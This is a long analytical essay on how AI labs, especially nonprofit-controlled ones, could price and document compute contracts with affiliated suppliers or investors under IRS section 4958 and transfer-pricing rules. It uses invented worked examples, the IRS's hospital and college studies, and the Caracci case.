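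The market for computing capacity is not yet transparent. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, issued its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). According to the law firm Baker Botts, the agency noted that buyers and sellers mostly set prices in private deals that they don't report, and that computing capacity may not be standardised enough for futures trading. Another law firm, Sidley (2026), lists the pricing power of a few large providers among the agency's concerns.

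That concentration causes a particular problem when the affiliated supplier is one of those providers. In its composite indexes, SemiAnalysis gives the largest cloud companies more weight than smaller ones, and it doesn't publish the companies' names. If an index includes Amazon's prices, a board that checks an Amazon contract against it is partly comparing Amazon with itself. The effect may be small, since each company contributes at most one price an hour to an index. A board could ask SemiAnalysis for a figure that excludes the affiliated supplier.

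### Building a file for 10,000 accelerators

The published indexes are a starting point, but the approvers need prices for something close to what the lab is buying. Suppose the lab renting 10,000 accelerators for three years finds four prices from unaffiliated suppliers and adjusts each one to match the contract on offer. The figures are invented.

| Evidence | Price per hour | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
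|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for the same chips, quantity and term | $2.40 | None | $2.40 |
| Contract that the customer can cancel on 90 days' notice | $2.50 | −$0.20, because the lab's contract has no such right | $2.30 |
| One-year contract for 2,000 chips | $2.55 | −$0.35 for the shorter term and smaller order | $2.20 |
| Contract without power or a building | $1.70 | +$0.30 for both | $2.00 |

The adjusted prices run from $2.00 to $2.40, but all except the bid depend on someone's estimate. If the approvers had assigned no value to the right to cancel, the second price would have stayed at $2.50 and become the top of the range. That change alone would let an affiliated supplier collect another $26.3 million. The person who chooses the adjustments therefore has nearly as much influence as the person who chooses the comparables, and shouldn't gain from the deal.

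Differences between chip generations are hard to adjust for because the price gap keeps changing. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put two recent Nvidia chips at $9.52 and $10.85 an hour in late November, a difference of about 14%. The weekly changes in the headline imply that the difference was roughly 27% a week earlier. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) shows a widening gap over a longer period. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median advertised price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45, while the median for the group released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. Those medians partly reflect changes in the mix of chips, because the listings in each group vary from month to month.

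Even a stable price gap wouldn't show which chip is the better value. SemiAnalysis notes that the newest systems are best for running many large models, while older H100s can be the cheapest way to train one. The lab's engineers could measure each chip's cost per unit of the lab's own work, and the approvers could compare those figures instead of hourly prices.

Networking matters most for training, when thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. A price for a few separate servers leaves out much of the networking cost. But public cloud prices often include software that a large lab doesn't want. Labs that sign the longest contracts usually rent bare machines and help design the cluster, according to SemiAnalysis.

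SemiAnalysis's one-year prices assume that the customer pays 25% in advance. On a three-year bill of $630.7 million, that would be $157.7 million. If the supplier applied it evenly to the monthly bills, the lab would pay it about a year and a half early on average. At 8% simple interest, paying early would cost the lab $18.9 million, or about 7 cents an hour. For the lab, a contract at $2.47 with no prepayment is therefore about as good as one at $2.40 with it.

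In some long deals, a large cloud company rents chips from a smaller one and passes them on to a lab. The smaller company can borrow cheaply because its direct customer has excellent credit, and the large company takes a share of the revenue. If the large company is also the lab's investor, the file should include the rent it pays the smaller company. The approvers can then judge separately whether the investor's credit is worth what the investor charges for it.

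### How few contracts match the largest ones

A company could realistically assemble a file like this for a purchase of several hundred million dollars. It would be much harder for Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon, each of which exceeds $100 billion. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors searched other companies' securities filings for Anthropic's contracts before Anthropic had made any filings of its own. The two largest contracts were included in Google's and Amazon's totals and not listed separately.

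The contracts with visible prices are poor matches:

- SpaceX's agreement is big enough, but much easier to cancel.
- TeraWulf is leasing Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky for 20 years. The lease appears to cover the site and its power, not the chips.
- CoreWeave's deal, reportedly worth about $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but not in its securities filings.

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a later comparison, adds a seven-year contract with Akamai for about $11.6 billion. That is about $1.66 billion a year, a tenth of the roughly $16.5 billion that Anthropic must pay Google annually. A director cannot convert any of these totals into a price per accelerator-hour without knowing the number and type of chips involved.

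The chips are often different too. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic largely with accelerators of their own design, and the new S&P assessments cover only Nvidia's. An Nvidia price is still relevant because the lab could have bought Nvidia capacity instead, but the approvers would need to know how much of the lab's work each chip can do and what it would cost to rewrite the software.

Contracts between other labs and their own investors may all include the same overcharge, so they are weak evidence of a fair price, even though their size, length and recency may make them look like the best matches. A lab's own past contracts can have the same flaw. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to press reports on its audited accounts that Cape Fear Advisors cite. If OpenAI's directors compared a new Microsoft contract with earlier ones, they would learn only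 whether Microsoft had become more expensive.

The sensible response is probably to commission a confidential survey, as the hospital board did for its executives' pay. An independent firm could collect contract prices from several labs and report only ranges, so that competitors wouldn't see each other's terms. But so few labs buy on this scale that it might be hard to hide who paid what.

### When the supplier also buys the lab's shares

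Suppose the affiliated supplier charges $2.60 an hour for each of the 10,000 accelerators. The three-year bill is $683.3 million. At $2.40, the top of the range, the lab would have paid $630.7 million, so the excess is $52.6 million. If section 4958 applies and the supplier is an insider, it would owe an initial tax of about $13.1 million.

Suppose the supplier also pays $500 million for new shares in the lab's for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controls. The IRS counts everything the two sides exchanged, so any overpayment for the shares is in effect a partial refund of the rent.

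| What the shares are worth | Overpayment for the shares | Effective price per hour | Compared with $2.00 to $2.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | None | $2.60 | Above the range |
| $460 million | $40 million | $2.45 | Above the range |
| $440 million | $60 million | $2.37 | Inside the range |

The chip contract passes or fails depending on whether the shares are worth $440 million or $460 million, a difference of just over 4%. Private companies' shares are rarely priced that precisely.

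Outsiders almost certainly can't do this calculation for Anthropic. According to Rijo, the exhibits to its share filing leave out prices per chip pod (a large group of linked chips), which are needed to work out the hourly price. They also leave out several conversion prices, which determine how many shares an investor gets for its notes, and the revenue targets and capacity units that govern further funding from Google and Amazon. Securities rules allow companies to withhold such details if they treat them as confidential and not material. Anthropic's directors can see these details, but directors at other labs can't use them as comparables.

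Even with full access to the terms, two well-informed parties can value the same investment very differently. Amazon holds convertible notes in Anthropic, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that on September 30, 2026, Amazon valued these notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. The gap is $15.7 billion, or 12% of the lower figure. A 12% disagreement over shares worth $440 million would be about $53 million, as much as the whole excess in the example.

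The two companies' accounts could both be correct despite the gap. Amazon reports the notes as an asset, while Anthropic reports them as a debt, and the reported value of a debt reflects the borrower's credit. Both companies were following accounting rules, not setting the price of a computing contract. Still, the accounting method can greatly affect the reported value. Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at about $79.44 per underlying share but its preferred shares at about $56.40, because it updates the value of the preferred shares only when it sees a new transaction price.

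The best evidence of what the lab's shares are worth may be the price paid by investors who sell it nothing. If such investors paid $92 a share shortly before the supplier paid $100 for the same kind of share, the supplier probably overpaid by about $8 a share, or $40 million on its $500 million purchase. If everyone paid $100 in the same round, there is little reason to think the supplier overpaid. The test isn't perfect, because the other investors may have paid more knowing that the lab had secured its chips.

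A simpler rule would require a fair price for the computing alone, with no credit for the shares. This is stricter than section 4958 and would sometimes reject a package that leaves the lab no worse off. But the supplier could then lower both the computing price and the share price. In the example, it could charge $2.37 an hour and pay $440 million for the shares, and the total value exchanged would be the same. If the supplier refused, the approvers should ask why. It may want to report more revenue, or the lab's executives may want a higher headline valuation, but neither is a good reason for a nonprofit to pay more for computing.

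### Payments that depend on later events

All these calculations assume that the price is known at signing, but many compute contracts leave part of it open. One approval can protect fixed payments for the whole life of a contract, even a ten-year one. Payments that aren't fixed need a new approval once the amount or formula is settled, and the IRS can judge them by facts up to the date of payment.

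The IRS's public guidance page *Initial contract exception* says a formula can count as fixed even if it depends on future events, as long as nobody has discretion in the calculation.

A usage fee is probably fixed if it charges a set rate for metered hours or a rate tied to a published index. The argument for the indexed rate is weaker if the supplier's own prices affect the index.

A minimum payment can raise the lab's cost for each hour it uses. Suppose the lab agrees to pay $2.30 an hour for all 262.8 million hours, whether or not it uses them. If it uses only 200 million, it still owes $604.4 million, or $3.02 for each hour used. A contract at the same rate that lets the lab decline hours is a much better deal, so the approvers should look for comparables with similar minimums.

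A supplier might accept $2.00 an hour plus 2% of the lab's revenue over the three years. If the lab honestly expects revenue of $5 billion, the share adds $100 million and brings the total to $2.38 an hour, which is inside the range. If revenue turns out to be $15 billion, the lab pays $3.14 an hour. Because the formula is fixed, the IRS would have to judge it by what people knew at signing. A low revenue forecast therefore makes the deal look cheap, which benefits an executive who owns part of the supplier. The approvers shouldn't take the forecast from that executive's staff.

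The Treasury once planned to write special rules for payments based on a nonprofit's revenue and reserved a section of the regulations for them. That section is still empty in the 2019 edition, and under the IRS manual, examiners are to use the general rules until the Treasury issues the special ones. A cap on the lab's total payment would help show that a revenue share is reasonable.

A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price set now. If the lab gives warrants to the supplier, their value adds to the cost of the computing. A contract at $2.30 an hour plus warrants worth $50 million at signing costs $2.49 an hour. If the warrants later became worth $500 million, using that value would raise the cost to $4.20. But if the contract fixed the number of shares and the conditions for receiving them, the IRS would probably have to use the $50 million value at signing. If an insider could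 decide whether the supplier had met the conditions, the payment would not be fixed and the later value could count.

These sums can be large. Cape Fear Advisors list a lessor's warrant among Anthropic's ties. The warrant is valued at $1.128 billion in a filing that does not name the issuer.

Warrants that the supplier gives the lab are in effect a discount. OpenAI's right to acquire Cerebras shares is an example. The full stake was worth $9.5 billion in May, after Cerebras went public, but that figure overstates the discount. The right was probably worth far less when the two companies signed, and OpenAI's directors needed an estimate of its value at that date.

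### Pricing capacity that nobody else sells

Multinational companies face a similar problem when one subsidiary sells to another. Section 482 of the US tax code lets the IRS reprice deals between businesses under common control, and companies use transfer-pricing methods to show that their prices match what unrelated parties would charge. These rules wouldn't normally apply to a lab's purchase from a minority investor, but the people approving the purchase could use the same methods.

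The comparable-price method uses sales between unrelated parties and adjusts for the differences, much as the file for the 10,000 accelerators does. It works better for electricity than for chips, because a data centre can use electricity regardless of how it was generated. If Helion ever delivers fusion power to OpenAI, the directors could compare its price with prices in other long-term power contracts, adjusting for location, reliability and the hours of supply.

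For chips that only the supplier makes, cost plus may be the more practical method. It starts with the supplier's cost of providing the capacity and adds the mark-up that independent companies earn on similar work. Suppose each accelerator, with its share of the servers, network and building, costs $40,000 and lasts four years, or $10,000 a year. Power, staff and repairs add $4,000 a year, for a total of about $1.60 an hour. With an assumed mark-up of 40%, the price is about $2.24 an hour.

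If the equipment lasts six years instead of four, the same method gives $1.70. Both lifetimes are defensible. Financial analysts used to criticise cloud companies for spreading the cost of their chips over six years, but demand for older H100s then rose. SemiAnalysis reported that customers renewed some H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier.

Cost plus also requires the supplier to disclose its costs, and someone has to decide how much of Google's or Amazon's chip-design budget to allocate to one customer. An inefficient supplier gets a higher price because its costs are higher. In a shortage, the method can also give a figure well below what other customers would pay, whereas the standard under section 4958 is fair market value. Cost plus is therefore better as a check on the other evidence than as a substitute for it. If the affiliated price is far above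 both cost plus and the nearest Nvidia rental, the approvers should expect a convincing explanation from the supplier.

The board can also check the price against the supplier's expected profit. SemiAnalysis estimates that specialist cloud companies usually earn an annual return of 13% to 19% on each project under long contracts with labs. If an affiliated supplier's own projections showed 35%, the board would have a good reason to revisit the price, unless the supplier was taking unusual risks.

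The calculated overcharge can be larger under transfer pricing rules. When the IRS uses the middle half of the comparables as its range and a price falls outside it, the IRS ordinarily adjusts the price to the median, not to the nearest edge of the range. The median of the four adjusted prices in the example is $2.25, so the overcharge to the lab under the $2.60 contract would be $92.0 million instead of $52.6 million. Section 4958 has no such rule, so an insider would argue for the top of the range and the IRS could argue for a lower price.

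Transfer-pricing rules also offer guidance on drafting payments whose amounts are uncertain. In an example from the Treasury's rules on sharing development costs, reprinted by TPcases as *§ 1.482-7(h)(2)(iii)(C) Example 4*, a company pays its affiliate in instalments based on forecast profits. If profits fall short, the contract reduces the third payment so that the total matches what the actual results would have justified. The IRS accepts the arrangement because the parties specified the adjustment clearly enough at the start.

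By contrast, the IRS rejects the term in TPguidelines' *§ 1.482-7(h)(2)(iii)(C) Example 7*, where the companies promise an adjustment but give no amount or formula. It also rejects the term in TPguidelines' *§ 1.482-7(h)(2)(iii)(C) Example 6*, which lets the paying company wait for the results before deciding whether to adjust. A compute contract would fit the accepted pattern if it cut the rent by 1% for every 1% the chips fell short of the promised speed. If the contract instead promised "a fair reduction" should the chips underperform, the lab would have to negotiate the amount with its own investor after the money was committed.

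## Third requirement: the written record, and who could challenge it

After they vote, the approvers must write down what they decided and what evidence they relied on. A lab could copy this requirement more easily than the other two. But the Treasury wrote it for an IRS examiner to check, and no examiner will check the minutes of a lab that section 4958 doesn't cover.

### What the minutes must contain

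The table lists what the Code of Federal Regulations requires the record to contain, alongside minutes for an invented contract. In the contract, a nonprofit lab rents 10,000 accelerators for three years from a chip company in which the lab's chief executive holds 40% of the votes. Comparable prices range from $2.00 to $2.40 an hour.

| Required entry | Minutes of the invented contract |
|---|---|
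| The terms and the date of approval | January 12. 10,000 accelerators for three years from February 1 at $2.45 an hour, or $643.9 million in total. |
| Who was present during the debate and who voted | Ames, Brandt and Cole debated and voted. |
| The comparability data and how the committee obtained it | One bid and three adjusted contract prices. The purchasing manager asked nine suppliers for bids and received one. A consultant made the adjustments. |
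| What conflicted members did | Dunn, who owns 3% of the supplier, answered questions about chip speed, left before the debate and did not vote. |
| The reason for a price outside the range | The bidder can't deliver until June 1. Renting elsewhere until then would cost $3.20 an hour, or $23.0 million more than at the bidder's rate. Paying $2.45 adds $13.1 million over three years. |

The committee has to include the last entry only because $2.45 is above the range. At $2.35, it would not have had to explain the price, so a wide range of comparables also makes it less likely that directors will have to justify a price in writing.

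The minutes don't have to include what the chief executive did, because the rule on conflicted people covers only those who would otherwise sit on the committee. A chief executive who isn't a member could have found the supplier and negotiated the price without appearing in the record. The entry on how the committee obtained its data gives a little information about the chief executive's role if it names the person who asked for the bids.

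Two older guides suggest additions to the record. Miller's *Rebuttable Presumption Procedure Is Key to Easy Intermediate Sanctions Compliance* includes a checklist for recording who voted in favour and where the nonprofit keeps the data. The checklist in *An Introduction to I.R.C. 4958 (Intermediate Sanctions)* has a space for each approver's education and experience, which affect how much evidence the committee needs. A lab should also record who proposed the supplier, who negotiated, and which other suppliers it did not contact.

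The committee must prepare the record before its next meeting or within 60 days of its final action, whichever is later. If the final action is on January 12, the 60 days end on March 13. The committee has until that date if it next meets on February 2, but if it next meets on April 6, it has until April 6. A committee that meets once a year could take almost a year. The committee must then approve the record as "reasonable, accurate and complete" within a reasonable time, which the regulation doesn't define in days.

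The extra time is a weakness because if chip rents jump in March, someone writing the minutes in April knows which comparables now look best. A lab that adopts the procedure voluntarily could require a finished record before anyone signs the contract.

Nonprofits must keep these records for as long as they might matter to a tax question, as the IRS noted in 2002. The presumption covers payments made in the last year of a ten-year contract, so the nonprofit has to keep the file longer than the contract lasts, and probably longer than most of its directors serve.

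### What the presumption does in a dispute with the IRS

In a tax dispute, the taxpayer usually has to show that the IRS is wrong, but when the presumption applies, the IRS must first discredit the comparability data. In the invented deal, an examiner might do this by finding a supplier that was offering the same chips for $1.90 but was never asked for a quote, or by showing that the consultant had badly misjudged an adjustment. Proof that the chief executive pushed hard for the contract wouldn't be enough, because it has no bearing on what others pay.

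The examiner could also challenge the procedure. If Cole owned part of the supplier, or the committee finished its minutes late, the presumption would never have arisen. This challenge is probably easier, since it requires no knowledge of chips. Even then, the supplier would owe nothing if the price was fair.

Miller, who directed the IRS's exempt-organisations office but was giving personal views, wrote that if pay data appeared appropriate, the agency "would not ordinarily challenge" it with data of its own. That is encouraging for a board with good records. But the article dates from around 2001 and deals only with pay, for which independent surveys are common, so an examiner might have less trust in four adjusted chip prices.

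A separate rule protects directors from the small tax on managers. Under the 2002 regulations, directors ordinarily don't count as knowingly approving an excess benefit if they disclosed all the facts to a suitable professional and relied on that person's reasoned written opinion. The professional can be the nonprofit's in-house lawyer. A speaker at the IRS hearing objected that appraisers and accountants can be unreliable, but the agency kept the rule. Even with such an opinion, the supplier still owes tax on any excess it received.

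### A ten-year contract when chip prices fall

The IRS may judge fixed payments only by facts from the signing date, unless one side substantially fails to perform.

Suppose the lab rents its 10,000 accelerators for ten years at a fixed $2.40 an hour, and the supplier replaces any that wear out. The market rate for equivalent capacity also starts at $2.40, then falls by 15% a year.

| Year | Market rate per hour | What the lab pays above the market rate that year |
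|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.40 | Nothing |
| 4 | $1.47 | $81 million |
| 7 | $0.91 | $131 million |
| 10 | $0.56 | $162 million |

Over the ten years the lab pays $2.1 billion, about $977 million more than it would have paid at each year's market rate. If nobody could have foreseen the fall in rents, none of the extra $977 million is an excess benefit. That seems right, because the supplier would have borne the loss if rents had risen, as H100 rents did in early 2026.

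If people already expected prices to fall, however, the IRS can use those expectations because they were facts on the signing date. If the whole market expected a fall of 15% a year, a fair flat rate for ten years was about $1.29, ignoring interest. The board would have mistaken a one-year price for a ten-year price, and the IRS could rebut the presumption with long-term contracts or futures prices from the month of signing. The approvers therefore need comparable contracts of similar length and a price forecast from someone who doesn't gain from the deal.

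A right to cancel shortens the protection, because the IRS treats the contract as new from the earliest date the lab could freely leave it. A lab that could leave after three years would have to repeat the procedure then to keep the presumption. This is good for the lab, because someone would have to check the price again.

The rule can also penalize a supplier for lowering its price. Suppose that in the sixth year, when the market rate is $1.06 an hour, the lab persuades the supplier to cut its price from $2.40 to $1.50. Such a large change creates a new contract, which the IRS can judge by current prices. The supplier has given up 90 cents an hour and may owe tax on the remaining 44 cents above the market rate, or about $38 million a year. It would have owed nothing if it had kept the original price.

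The parties can avoid this by agreeing at the start on a formula that lowers the rent when a published index falls. Miller thought yearly pay rises tied to official cost-of-living figures wouldn't require a new approval, and the same reasoning should apply to automatic price cuts.

A promise to spend a minimum amount is harder to classify. Suppose a nonprofit lab made a promise like the one Anthropic made to Amazon, and the supplier could set its hourly rates later. The contract would fix the total but not the amount of computing it bought. The IRS defines a fixed payment as one made for "specified services or property", so it could argue that this payment doesn't qualify and use later prices as evidence.

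### How well paperwork protects companies in transfer-pricing cases

Multinational companies have much more experience with this kind of defence. When the IRS reprices a deal between affiliated companies and finds that they underpaid tax, it can add a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% in larger cases. According to The Tax Adviser's *The historic shift in transfer pricing penalty enforcement*, the only defence is documentation. The company must have reasonably applied an approved pricing method, finished its documentation by the time it filed its tax return, and handed it over within 30 days of a request.

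Until the late 2010s, examiners rarely sought the penalty from a company with a proper file. In 2018, an IRS directive required examiners to consider penalties whenever a case passed fairly low thresholds, and they must now justify leaving a penalty out. The Tax Adviser reports that most notable transfer-pricing cases that reached the courts after 2020 involved penalties, and that most or all of the companies had documentation. Some examiners dismiss a file because they disagree with its pricing method.

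Courts have been more lenient so far. In September 2025, a federal court in Michigan ruled that the drug company Perrigo owed no transfer-pricing penalty because it had reasonably relied on a qualified adviser's documentation, even though it defended its prices in court with a different method. The court gave little weight to the government's argument that the original analysis had undercompensated the US company, since penalties are only at issue when someone has been underpaid.

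This is one ruling, and the article's contributors are from or associated with KPMG, a firm that prepares such documentation. But their account suggests that a good file can persuade a judge, even if it may not deter an examiner. An older case shows the value of having any file. The owners of a closely held business claimed that a document explaining their management fees existed but couldn't produce it, and they had to pay more than $1 million in penalties.

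Transfer-pricing documents protect a company only from the penalty, so the company still owes the extra tax if the IRS's price is right. The presumption under section 4958 is stronger because it helps the insider avoid the tax itself. In both cases, people keep careful files because an examiner may ask to see them.

### When no tax applies

The procedure is hard to move to for-profit labs mainly because the presumption protects people against a tax. In the chip case, the supplier would owe 25% of any excess, so it benefits most from the board's careful work. If Anthropic's directors followed every step for a contract with Amazon, Amazon would be no safer, since it owes no such tax. Nobody would have to presume that the price was fair, and no agency would be responsible for proving otherwise.

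The written record might still help the directors in a lawsuit. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Rebuttable Presumption of Reasonableness Procedures* argues that careful approval protects a charity and its board even when the recipient isn't an insider, because an overpayment can still divert charitable assets. Directors of a for-profit lab would probably also want a good record in court.

But a frank record can also help the other side, as the OpenAI employees who avoided the Helion channel feared. A lab with no tax protection to gain might decide that short, vague minutes are safer. Unless the lab creates its own sanction through its charter or contracts, the value of the record depends on who else can read it and act on it.

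### What the public can read

A covered nonprofit must report many of its deals with insiders on Schedule L of Form 990, its annual tax return. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* lists excess benefit transactions, loans, grants and business deals, generally including those with insiders' relatives and affiliated companies. Nonprofits must report the first three kinds whatever their size. Business deals must be reported only above certain thresholds, such as total payments of more than $100,000 in a year, according to Tax990's *Schedule L*. Any large chip rental would exceed that amount.

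Schedule L lists the insider's name, the relationship, the amount and a short description. Anyone can ask for the return, with its schedules, for three years, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*. California's attorney general also posts charities' returns online, without the schedule of donors, as the law firm Adler & Colvin explains in *Exempt Organizations Can Redact Donor Identifying Information*.

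Disclosure is slow. On December 1, 2026, The New York Times reported on the OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A deal from January 2025 would have been nearly two years old by then. The return probably wouldn't list the compute contracts anyway, because Schedule L covers deals with the filing organisation and OpenAI Group is a separate corporation.

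Anthropic's share filing includes contract terms that a Form 990 would not, but it leaves out the prices needed to judge the deals. Its 33 exhibits, which Rijo lists, include a chip lease and financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. They contain pages of contract language on interest, cancellation and delivery. The nonprofit's Form 990 would show that an insider received $110 million, but not whether the chips were worth that much.

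A supplier's filings sometimes fill gaps in the public record. Five months before Anthropic filed publicly, SpaceX disclosed in its share filing what Anthropic would pay it, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) takes its $18 billion figure for Amazon's investments from Amazon's quarterly report. Outsiders get this information only when a contract is large enough for the supplier to disclose.

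### Who could challenge a contract instead of the IRS

At a lab whose parent is a charity, state attorneys general come closest to filling the IRS's role. They can demand documents from the charity, sue its directors and ask a court to order the return of money. The presumption doesn't bind them, since the Code of Federal Regulations expressly leaves duties under other federal and state laws in place. A complete file would be useful evidence for OpenAI, but California's attorney general wouldn't have to rebut the presumption as the IRS must.

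If California investigated the Cerebras contract, as EyesOnOpenAI has asked, the committee's minutes would be among the first documents to request. They should show which directors disclosed Cerebras shares and whether those directors left the room. At Anthropic and SpaceX, state officials would have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud, because no charity owns either business.

The SEC can see more than the public because its staff may require an unredacted copy of an exhibit. It can act against a company that misleads investors about an affiliated contract, but it doesn't decide whether the price was too high. If a lab accurately disclosed that it had overpaid its chief executive's company by $10 million, the SEC might have little to object to, even though investors would have good reason to object. The SEC's staff may already know more about OpenAI's contracts than outsiders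 do, since the company has filed confidentially.

Shareholders lose money when a lab overpays, so they have a direct reason to complain. Delaware law lets a shareholder inspect certain company records, including board minutes, for a proper purpose, and sue on the company's behalf. This makes a written record more valuable at a for-profit lab than the lack of a tax might suggest. But any money recovered normally goes to the company, and a small investor has little at stake. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion and overpaid by $1 billion, someone with $1 million of its shares would lose about $1,000.

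The large investors have more at stake, but several of them are also the suppliers. If Google overcharged Anthropic by $1 billion and Amazon owned 12% of Anthropic, Amazon's share of the loss would be $120 million. That is enough to justify a lawsuit, but Amazon has a similar contract and might not want a court to examine such deals. Public shareholders can't easily replace the directors either, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders choose them.

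A controlling foundation has the most power, because it can replace directors without proving anything in court. With its 26% stake, the OpenAI Foundation would also bear about $260 million of a $1 billion overcharge, more than six times the roughly $41 million in grants that Slashdot reports it awarded in 2025. But all of its directors except Kolter and Christiano also sit on the board whose decisions they would be reviewing.

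Anthropic's trust can remove the directors it elects. Its trustees own no shares, so they lose no money from an overcharge, but they also have no reason to hide one. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. That may disappoint people who hoped it would protect the company's mission, but it suits the trust to checking supplier contracts. OpenAI could send the full record of each affiliated contract to Kolter and Christiano within 60 days of approval, and Anthropic could send its records to the trustees, with the prices left in.

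## How the procedure has worked at nonprofits

Nonprofits have used the three-step procedure for about 25 years, mostly to set executives' pay. The best evidence on how well it works comes from two IRS studies, one of hospitals and one of colleges. Most of the boards the IRS examined followed the procedure, and the IRS rarely found that they had overpaid anyone. This could be because the procedure keeps pay fair or because it makes unfair pay hard to prove.

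### The hospital study

The IRS began a study of nonprofit hospitals in 2006. It sent a questionnaire to 544 of them, and 487 completed it, according to the law firm Caplin & Drysdale's *IRS Releases Hospital Report*. *Executive Compensation*, the pay chapter of the IRS's final report, reports that 98% of the hospitals that answered the question said people without a conflict of interest approved pay in advance. The most common evidence was published pay surveys, which 87% used. Nearly all the hospitals said they paid within the range of their comparability data.

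The IRS didn't verify these answers, but it examined 20 of the hospitals, chosen because they paid a lot for their size and type. Their top executives received $1.4 million on average, compared with $490,000 among all the hospitals that answered the questionnaire, according to the IRS (2009). Seventeen of the 20 met the requirements for the presumption. Examiners checked those hospitals' pay against other surveys and the hospitals' own data, and decided nobody owed the tax.

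Officials told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that at least one of the three hospitals that did not meet the requirements had overpaid (*IRS Releases Long Awaited Report on Hospital Pay and Services*). This is weak evidence that the procedure works. If exactly one of the 20 hospitals had overpaid and the procedure made no difference, there was a 15% chance it would be among those three. The IRS also had to prove its case only against the 17 hospitals that met the requirements, so it would have found fault with them less often even if their pay had been just as excessive.

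In *Statement by Lois Lerner* (2009), the IRS's director for exempt organisations said that nearly all the hospital pay was reasonable under the current legal standard, though some of it was "quite substantial". She said the agency needed to look more closely at the quality of the comparability data. The IRS conceded that members of the public might have a different idea of what is reasonable. Comparing each hospital with the others can't show whether all of them pay too much.

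### The college study

The IRS looked harder at the data in its next study, described in the *Colleges and Universities Compliance Project Final Report* (2013). It sent questionnaires to 400 randomly chosen colleges and examined 34 whose answers and tax returns suggested problems. The findings on reasonable pay cover only the private colleges, about half of the 34, because section 4958 generally doesn't apply to public ones. Those private colleges had tried to follow the procedure for 94% of their insiders.

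IRS engineers trained in valuation then checked whether the colleges had compared themselves with similar institutions. About 20% of the private colleges, probably three or four of them, failed to qualify for the presumption because of their data. Some had compared themselves with colleges that differed in location, endowment, enrollment or selectivity. Some pay studies included no explanation of how the colleges were chosen, and in some surveys it was unclear whether the figures covered only salary or total pay.

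The choice of comparison colleges can decide whether pay looks reasonable. The IRS noted that the same pay might be at the 25th percentile in one group and the 90th in another. When the engineers corrected a college's list, the pay usually moved to a higher percentile. Honest mistakes should have overstated the percentile about as often as they understated it, so the boards or their advisers probably tended to pick comparisons that made their college's pay look modest.

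The final report nonetheless mentions no section 4958 tax on any of these insiders. The examiners were willing to challenge colleges on other matters, and they raised the taxable business income of 90% of the colleges they examined, by about $90 million in total. But it is easier to show that a college deducted the wrong expense than to show that its president earns more than any similar college would pay.

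Colleges that the IRS did not examine seem to use the procedure less. *A Word to the Wise About Executive Compensation*, from AGB, an association of college governing boards, reports that about half of eligible institutions used it for their top executives. In the IRS's questionnaire, 31% of colleges reported that officers approved other officers' pay, and 54% reported that officers approved key employees' pay. An officer who approves a boss's pay has a conflict of interest, but one who approves a subordinate's pay does not necessarily have one.

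### How often insiders pay the tax

The IRS's published statistics don't show how often anyone pays the section 4958 tax. *Excise Taxes, Calendar Year 2024* (IRS, 2026) counts 3,099 returns reporting $733.6 million of excise taxes, but it covers only the taxes that charities, foundations and certain trusts owe themselves. It has no data on taxes reported by individuals, who are usually the ones who owe the section 4958 tax.

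The IRS has sometimes examined pay at many nonprofits at once. In 2004 it began a project covering tax years that started in 2002 (IRS, 2007). Mondaq's *IRS Sharpens Focus on Tax Exempt Organization Compensation* puts the original number of examinations at 782. The IRS added 179 more because some organisations had given unsatisfactory answers to its letters.

Examiners also need accurate returns to choose their cases. In 2007 Senator Charles Grassley complained that nonprofits were failing to file the required pay schedules, according to the American Hospital Association. If a nonprofit leaves an insider's pay off its return, the IRS is unlikely to notice if the pay is too high.

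The 25% tax would deter a purely self-interested insider only if the chance of being caught were at least 80%, and the published figures give no reason to think it is anywhere near that high.

### How the IRS lost the Caracci case

The Fifth Circuit's *Caracci v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2006) shows how badly a challenge to a price can go. The Caracci family ran Sta-Home, three tax-exempt agencies that provided home health care in rural Mississippi. In 1995 the agencies transferred all their assets to new for-profit companies owned by the family. In return, the companies took over about $13.5 million of the agencies' liabilities. If the assets were worth more than that, the family had received an excess benefit.

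| Who valued the deal | Excess benefit to the family |
|---|---|
| The IRS in its tax notices, 1999 | $18.5 million |
| The IRS's expert at trial | $7.3 million |
| The Tax Court, 2002 | $5.2 million |
| The family's expert | None. The liabilities exceeded the assets by $0.6 million to $2.4 million. |
| The Fifth Circuit, 2006 | None |

The IRS demanded $256 million in tax on an excess that it put at $18.5 million. That is about six times the sum of the 25% and 200% taxes on that amount, presumably because the IRS counted the same excess against several relatives and companies. It had taken the $18.5 million figure from a preliminary memo that made no allowance for the liabilities the companies had taken over. The IRS defended the notices until the trial began, when it admitted that they were wrong.

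According to its internal documents, the IRS rushed because the statute of limitations was running out and because it wanted to stop the family from correcting the deal, which would have reduced the penalties.

The family's expert witness, whom the IRS had tried to hire, spent eight weeks in Mississippi studying the business. The expert the IRS hired instead spent two days there, one of them in a hotel room trying to trace lost luggage, and had never worked on home health care.

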